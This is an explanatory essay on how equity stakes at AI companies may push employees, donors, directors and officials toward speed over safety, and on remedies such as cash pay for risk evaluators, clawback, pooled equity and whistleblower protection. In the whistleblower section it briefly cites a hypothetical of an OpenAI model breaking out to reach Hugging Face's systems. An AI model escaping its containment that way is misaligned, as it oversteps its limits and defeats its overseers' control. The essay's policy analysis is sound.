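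A reviewer might have a budget of $20 million a year, half of it from Anthropic staff. Suppose it reports that a new Anthropic model is unsafe, and the company's share price falls by 30 per cent. If the donors cut their gifts in proportion, the reviewer loses $3 million. If they take offence and stop giving, it loses $10 million. As with employees who speak out, other people's reaction may matter more than the fall in the share price. The reviewer can anticipate these losses even if the donors make no threats.

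METR, which tests how capable and controllable AI models are, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policy on donations from AI companies' employees. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient.

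These stakes could also have a subtler effect on which groups get money at all. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is not neutral, since her group was turned down, and Coefficient may just doubt that protests work. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient has also conceded that it holds too large a share of the field's funding, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Donors from Anthropic might correct only some of them, because many of these donors share Coefficient's outlook.

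By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, and its employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. This giving doesn't look like an attempt to avoid regulation. But rules that bind every company may do Anthropic little harm, so we can't tell from these gifts whether the donors would pay for a campaign to stop Anthropic alone.

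### Two advisers

Karnofsky has closer ties to Anthropic than almost anyone else in AI safety philanthropy. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and used to share a house with her brother Dario. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. Anthropic didn't announce the appointment, but confirmed it when Mathews and Goldman asked. Financial Express reported that Daniela Amodei's holding in the prospectus includes options and RSUs that belong to Karnofsky.

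The policy Karnofsky rewrote no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when a competitor already has a comparable model. This makes an expensive pause less likely, so it favours shareholders. He has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing down, and critics have called this motivated reasoning. They could be right, but many people with no shares also think a company achieves little by stopping alone. Comparing his views before and after he acquired his financial interest wouldn't show whether the critics are right, because he and Daniela Amodei were a couple before Anthropic existed.

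Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI when it launched in 2023, for a salary of one dollar and no equity. But he owned part of Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded that tests AI systems for security flaws. In 2024 his centre's political arm was sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill that would have required audits of large AI models, and opponents said that Gray Swan could profit from it. That July, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists fighting the bill to do the same. He kept supporting the bill until the governor vetoed it. This suggests that his shares were not the reason for his support, although backing down after giving them up would have been embarrassing.

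### Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's directors may own its shares, and the amounts differ greatly. The table shows how much each director would lose if a pause cut the listing price by 30 per cent, based on the holdings Financial Express took from the prospectus.

| Director | Shares after the listing | Value at $83 | Loss from a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniela Amodei | 238.0 million | $19.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
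| Dario Amodei | 237.3 million | $19.7 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Vas Narasimhan | 176,050 | $14.6 million | $4.4 million |
| Reed Hastings | 9,410 | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Christopher Liddell | 9,410 | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Yasmin Razavi | None in her own name | – | – |

Some of the smaller figures understate the person's financial interest. Razavi is a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, whose funds own Anthropic shares. She disclaims ownership of those shares, but venture capital partners usually receive part of their funds' profits. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the listing, nearly 400 times the value of his own. Liddell and his wife were considering buying up to $3 million of shares. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, holds nearly all of his shares through a company he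 controls, and only 6,280 of them come from RSUs.

The trustees, who may not own shares, appointed both Hastings and Narasimhan. The rule keeps the trustees' choice of directors free of a financial stake, but it doesn't do the same for the directors' own votes. A loss of $0.2 million is trivial for Hastings, whose fortune comes from Netflix. The two Amodeis have far more to lose, and they know the most about the models the board has to judge.

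### What the law asks of US officials

An official in Karnofsky's position would probably commit a crime by working on rules for Anthropic. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code forbids executive-branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their financial interests. A spouse's or minor child's interests count as the employee's own. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the breach was wilful.

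A particular matter can be a contract with one company or a regulation for one industry. The law doesn't cover broad policy that affects many different groups. An official with shares in the chipmaker Nvidia could therefore help write a national economic strategy, but would break the law by working on limits to chip exports.

The simplest way to comply is recusal, which means staying out of the matter. That is impractical for officials whose whole job is AI policy, so they often have to sell their shares. Selling shares bought for $1 million and now worth $10 million would normally cost an official about $2.1 million in federal tax. If the Office of Government Ethics gives her a certificate of divestiture, she can postpone that tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. Special government employees, who work for the government for no more than 130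 days a year, can't get a certificate.

The government can also grant a waiver, which lets an official keep an investment and still work on matters that affect it. The person who appointed the official must find that the investment is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Reviewers may compare the investment with everything else the official owns. This favours richer officials, because a $5 million stake is half of a $10 million fortune but only 1 per cent of a $500 million one.

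### David Sacks and other officials

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. According to a White House waiver that March, he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of it his own. That waiver and a second one, covering AI, stated that he had sold or was selling most of his holdings in both fields and that the rest were too small to matter.

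In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, directly or through funds, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The public documents didn't give the value of the investments he had kept. His critics argued that he was shaping policy for an industry in which he was still an investor. Sacks rejected the report, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The claim about money is plausible, because the tax rules didn't allow him a certificate to postpone the tax on his sales.

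The count of 449 stakes shows how widely Sacks had invested, but it is a poor measure of how much he could gain. Almost every software company now claims to use AI, and many tiny stakes could be worth less than one large one. Sacks has pressed for lighter regulation, which would help many of these companies. But he had argued on his podcast against regulating AI before he took office, so he would probably have given similar advice without the shares. The waivers made his position lawful, but they rest on the White House's judgement of its own adviser.

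Other officials have disclosed smaller stakes. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported in 2025 that Stephen Miller, a deputy White House chief of staff, had disclosed between $100,001 and $250,000 of stock in Palantir, which sells AI software to the government. Section 208 applies to Miller, but it doesn't cover the president or members of Congress. In January 2025 Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman, disclosed that her husband had bought options on Nvidia and Alphabet shares. Later that year, Trump disclosed bonds from Meta and the chipmaker Broadcom. A bond pays a fixed amount however fast the company grows, so it gives its owner much less reason to want speed than an option does.

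### Scarce experts and bought influence

Defenders of these arrangements say few people understand advanced AI, and most who do have worked for or invested in the companies that build it. Congress accepted a version of this argument by allowing waivers for members of federal advisory committees when the need for their services outweighs the conflict of interest. Berger said government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, which suggests the shortage is real. thezvi wrote that Anthropic's Trust, whose members have no shares, looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

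But a shortage of experts doesn't mean they have to keep their shares. Hendrycks gave his up and kept advising, and METR does some of the field's most technical work while turning down company money. Experts can also explain a danger to people with no stake and leave the decision to them. The case for letting experts keep their shares is stronger for part-time advisers, who might refuse to serve if they had to sell everything for a few months' work.

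Early investors argue instead that their money bought influence for safety and kept out people who cared less about it. Good Ventures' experience with OpenAI is a discouraging precedent, although it received no shares. It donated $30 million over three years from 2017, according to Newsio, and Karnofsky joined the board. After he left in 2021, Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director. She voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and lost her seat when the staff revolted. FTX paid far more for its stake in Anthropic but got less influence. Dario Amodei later said that he had kept Bankman-Fried off Anthropic's board and sold him non-voting shares.

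Tallinn and Moskovitz may have done better. They backed Anthropic before it had a product, and having patient investors may have made it easier for the founders to promise a trust control of the board. But Amazon and Google later invested billions on similar terms, so investors with no special interest in safety also accepted them. Critics add that the early money helped create another competitor in the race.

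Those first shares now carry very little influence under Anthropic's new voting structure, so their holders can no longer justify keeping them as a way to steer the company. Investors who want to sell to end their conflict of interest may have to wait. Most existing holders can't sell freely for up to 180 days after the listing, and those with more than 0.5 per cent of the company can't for up to 365 days, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

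## What could weaken the link between pay and speed?

Anthropic bars its trustees from owning its shares, and officials who regulate an industry often have to sell their shares in it. Some similar ideas for AI companies' employees would change what they receive or when they can sell it, while others would protect employees who speak up from losing what they already have. AI companies have tried few of these ideas, so most of the evidence comes from banks, refineries and other workplaces.

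### Pay the people who judge risk in cash

Scholl (2024) proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* that AI companies stop giving equity to the people who decide whether models are safe to build and release. He argued that almost everyone whose job was to warn of danger stood to lose huge sums by doing so. An evaluator paid in cash would earn the same whether or not she approved a model.

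Paying employees in cash instead of equity would also change who takes the job. The value of cash doesn't depend on the company's success, so the company would no longer put off recruits who expect governments to halt AI development.

The first objection to replacing equity with cash is the cost. One commenter on *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risk. For 100 evaluators, it would cost about $60 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its listing. *Startup Equity*, a blog post about young companies in general, suggests that companies sell investors the stock they would have given staff and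 pay staff with the proceeds.

Recruiting evaluators without offering them equity is a harder problem. Someone who joined Anthropic in March 2025 and took $1 million in cash instead of shares would have missed a gain of $13.8 million by the time of the listing. A company can pay evaluators extra cash, but it can't match a gain that nobody foresaw, so good candidates may choose research jobs that come with equity. The company must also decide who counts as an evaluator, and a separate pay scheme would make it harder for people to move between evaluation and other jobs.

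A commenter who favoured the proposal thought the strongest objection to it was about loyalty. When an evaluator with equity recommends a halt, everyone can see that she will lose money too, so colleagues may accept the painful decision more readily. Another commenter replied that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that nobody's loyalty matters. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect real companies to work that well.

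An evaluator's warning is more credible when it could lower the value of her own shares, but this helps only if she gives the warning. If her shares have already led her to judge a dangerous model safe, she won't warn anyone and nobody will notice the mistake. That is a good reason to pay her in cash instead of shares, though she would still have any shares she already owns, and executives who can overrule her would still have theirs.

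### Defer pay and take it back after failures

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make bankers wait several years for part of their bonuses, which is called deferral. Under malus, a bank can cancel deferred pay before the employee receives it, and under clawback it can recover money it has already paid. An AI company could likewise lock up its leaders' shares for five years and cancel them if a model those leaders approved caused serious harm.

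European Union rules require banks to defer at least 40 per cent of large bonuses for key risk-takers, usually for four or five years. They also cap bonuses at one year's fixed pay, or two years' with shareholders' approval. Britain scrapped its version of the cap in 2023. In 2025 it also cut the minimum time the most senior bankers must wait for the last of a deferred bonus from seven years to four. In 2010 the US Congress ordered regulators to restrict bank pay that encourages excessive risk. They proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but put none into force.

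If an American listed company corrects its accounts, it must recover any extra incentive pay its executives received because of the original figures. This rule now applies to Anthropic, but releasing a dangerous model would not in itself require a company to correct its accounts. The rule also excludes shares that vest only with time.

Studies of these measures give mixed results. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner found that banks made up for the EU bonus cap by raising fixed pay, and found no fall in risk-taking. Chan and colleagues studied American companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks. Managers manipulated the accounts less, but did more to raise reported profits in ways clawbacks didn't cover, such as cutting research. In a laboratory experiment by Bank of England researchers, caps and malus made volunteers more cautious, but the effect weakened when their bonus also depended on hitting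 a performance target. AI companies trying to beat their rivals have such targets.

Clawback also does little to deter executives from taking small risks of disaster. Suppose an executive has $10 million in locked shares, and an early release would raise the price by 5 per cent, a gain of $500,000. If the release has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm that leads the company to cancel all her shares, her expected loss is about $100,000. Clawback would deter her only if she thought the chance was about 5 per cent or higher. A catastrophe might also leave nobody able to recover the money.

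Badly designed deferral could make other problems worse. If the deferred shares are unvested, a worried employee has more to lose by resigning, so the shares should be hers to keep if she leaves. OpenAI once threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity. A company could abuse a power to take back pay in the same way, which is a reason to let an outside body decide when to use it. People who would lose money over an incident also have a motive to hide it, which a clawback rule could reduce by sparing anyone who reported the problem promptly.

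### Tie bonuses to safety

A company could instead pay managers more when safety improves. In research on workplace injuries, companies that did this had fewer injuries, although the link may not be causal.

BP's refinery in Texas City shows how a safety bonus can miss the main danger. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the bonus scheme measured safety by the rate of recordable injuries, and in 2004 the refinery had the lowest rate in its history. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. Even accurate injury figures can mislead, because the rate of slips and cuts is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

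AI companies would face the same difficulty. They could count incidents, failed safety tests or the harmful requests a model refuses, but these figures may have little to do with the chance of a catastrophe. Staff could also improve the numbers by choosing easier tests or classifying fewer events as incidents. To address this, companies could let outside evaluators choose the tests afterwards. They could also reward people for finding faults, which may bring in some trivial reports but gives nobody a reason to hide a serious fault.

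Gains in the share price can outweigh a safety bonus, even one based on a good measure of safety. An employee with $5 million in equity gains $100,000 when the price rises by 2 per cent, enough to make up for losing a $100,000 safety bonus. No ordinary bonus would matter to a founder with $20 billion.

### Let staff sell sooner

An employee who sells shares and spreads the money across other investments depends less on one company's valuation. In the earlier model, selling also lowered the risk of death she would accept in exchange for speed.

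The timing of sales matters as well as the amount. The employee in an earlier example lost $150,000 because a three-month pause cut the price by 30 per cent just before she was due to sell $500,000 of shares. If she had spread the same sale evenly over 12 months, only three instalments would have fallen in the pause:

3 × ($500,000 ÷ 12) × 0.30 = $37,500.

Frequent small share sales would weaken the pressure that builds before a tender offer or a selling window. Anthropic's staff could make such sales under the advance plans most of them must already use, if the company opened the windows more often. OpenAI would have to arrange more frequent tenders. Having cash also makes it easier for an employee to resign or to risk her job by speaking up.

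The objection is that people who can sell early care less about what happens later. In one of the whistleblowing experiments, people with freely tradable stock were less willing to report wrongdoing than people who had to hold theirs. A founder who has already secured a fortune may also take more risk with the rest. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes venture capitalists giving founders more equity and control while startups took unprecedented risks. Investors who want a founder to take bigger risks may be glad to let her sell some shares, because she then has less to fear from failure.

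A long-term stake gives an employee a reason to be careful with the company, but it may not make her careful with everyone else. If she thinks a slowdown is the main threat to the company's future, holding her shares for ten years gives her a lasting reason to oppose one. The case for letting people sell shares early is strongest for ordinary employees, because founders could sell billions of dollars' worth and still have most of their wealth in one company.

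### Give staff a share in their rivals' success

Suppose a company slows down while its main rival does not, and as a result its share price falls by 30 per cent and the rival's rises by 20 per cent. An employee with $10 million in her own company's shares would lose $3 million. If the two companies had pooled their employees' equity, so that half of her $10 million was in the rival's shares, she would lose $1.5 million on her own company's shares and gain $1 million on the rival's, a net loss of $500,000.

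Pooling weakens the employee's wish to beat the rival, but she and the rival's staff would still want the whole industry to grow quickly. If both companies slowed down and both share prices fell by 20 per cent, she would lose $2 million whichever company's shares she held.

Antitrust law is the main obstacle to pooling. Companies whose staff profit from each other's success have less reason to compete on speed, which is what makes pooling attractive, but also less reason to compete on price, and competition authorities could object to both. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that American air fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher where the same large investors owned competing airlines, though other economists dispute the result. An employee could instead buy a broad stock-market fund on her own, which requires no agreement between companies, but the fund would contain little of Anthropic and, while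 OpenAI stays private, none of OpenAI. Buying a rival's shares directly could break insider-trading rules if she knew about an unreleased model that would affect their price.

A windfall clause avoids most of the antitrust problem because each company could adopt it alone. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company promises to give away much of any profit above an enormous threshold. This would reduce the prize for winning a race. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns worked in a similar way until the company dropped it, so a promise of this kind needs to be hard to cancel.

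One commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay staff only if their company or the world produced AI that was safely making life much better. Employees would then profit even if a careful rival built such AI first. But someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met, and staff would need other pay in the meantime.

### Protect the equity of people who speak up

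By the earlier estimates, an ordinary employee who dissents has far more to fear from losing her job than from a lower share price. Whistleblower law addresses the fear of losing a job, but it usually protects people who report lawbreaking, and many AI employees worry about conduct that is dangerous but legal.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|
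| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Yes, for catastrophic risks, but only if the employee's job is to deal with safety risks |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Pending in early November | Yes |
| SEC rule 21F-17 (federal) | In force | No, unless the company may also have misled investors |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Applies to breaches of the AI Act since August | Partly, if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |

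SB 53 protects all employees who report a breach of the act. Only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An engineer who trains the model may see such a danger first but not be protected for reporting it. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

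Within those limits the law is fairly strong. Companies may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the state attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the whistleblower every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in the report. If a court orders a company to stop retaliating, the order stays in force during an appeal.

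Congress may replace SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would move the regulation of frontier AI safety from California, New York and Illinois to the federal government, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft it was based on had its own whistleblower protections, but staff could lose some protection if those in the final version were weaker than SB 53's.

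The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people. It would cover any current or former employee or contractor who reports a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that an OpenAI model might break out and reach Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether she could safely have warned the government under current law.

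Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The bill adopts the standard of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

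Under the bill, an employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill doesn't mention equity. Suppose the researcher halfway through her grant earns a salary of $300,000, is dismissed with $4 million unvested, and wins after a year. Twice her lost salary is $600,000, so recovering most of her loss would depend on the court also restoring the shares or counting them in her compensation.

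Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026, he and Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and that Democrats will then control both chambers. Three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats, so it could well be reintroduced.

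SEC rule 21F-17 bars companies, whether private or listed, from obstructing anyone who wants to tell the US securities regulator about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Misleading investors about safety can be a securities offence, though a reckless release isn't one in itself. Anthropic has now made many statements to its shareholders about risk, so its staff have more they could report under this rule than before the listing.

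The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may breach the Act. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. An employee in San Francisco could file one, but if she were fired in California, she probably couldn't rely on a European court to reverse the dismissal.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects someone who takes a warning straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did on X. The EU directive does so only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or a report that the authorities ignored. Legislators have a reason to limit this protection, since a public post can reveal security flaws or trade secrets. But an employee who thinks officials won't act has to choose between making a protected report that they expect to fail and going public without that protection.

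### Should whistleblowers be paid?

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws on a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27 per cent a financial one. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of them, and 43 to 57 per cent suffered career damage.

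Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. Two US financial regulators already pay 10 to 30 per cent, and Beri and Baker would go higher for AI because whistleblowers there risk such lucrative careers. Few of the 30 people had financial motives, but only four used a channel that could have paid them, so Beri and Baker don't think this counts against rewards. They also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing.

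Paying people to report could weaken their moral reasons for doing so. Experiments on this have had mixed results, but in a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who could collect 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, the top motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Payment could also encourage false reports. The US securities regulator received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and rewarded 47 people, so an AI whistleblower office would need enough staff to find the few useful tips.

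The sample includes only successful and mostly famous whistleblowers, so it can't show how many more people would report for money. A reward would matter most to those who knew something and kept quiet. The earlier finding that employees exposed far more fraud in healthcare, where rewards are common, is better evidence on this.

Rewards are also a share of penalties, and SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation. Even 30 per cent of that would be $300,000, less than a tenth of the researcher's $4 million in unvested shares. At that rate, the penalty would have to be over $13 million for the reward to make up her loss. If the company's conduct was dangerous but legal, there would be no penalty and so no reward. The federal bill would protect someone who reported such conduct, but it offers no reward.

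### Which remedy reaches which bias?

The remedies act on different routes from equity to speed.

| Remedy | What it weakens | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for risk evaluators | Their motivated reasoning, and the tendency to recruit optimists | Executives' stakes, fear of dismissal |
| Deferral and clawback | Leaders' interest in quick gains, pressure from sale dates | Can make leaving costlier and reward concealment |
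| Safety bonuses | Managers' reasons to cut corners | Large stakes outweigh them, and staff can game the measures |
| Earlier and more regular sales | Pressure from sale dates, dependence on one valuation | Founders' remaining stakes, and weaker concern for the long term |
| Pooled equity | The wish to beat a rival | The shared wish for fast growth |
| Whistleblower protection | Fear of managers | Biased beliefs, colleagues' resentment, leaders' stakes |

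Options with exercise prices near the current share price need a separate fix, because they reward risky plans. A company could grant RSUs instead.

Cash pay and legal protection work best together. Paying an evaluator in cash makes her judgement more trustworthy, but she could still lose her job for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Legal protection makes it safer for her to report a danger once she has recognised it, but doesn't help her recognise it.

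These remedies would do little to change the incentives of a founder with $20 billion in shares. A company could instead let people with little or no equity decide whether to release a model, as Anthropic has partly done by letting its trustees choose most of the board.
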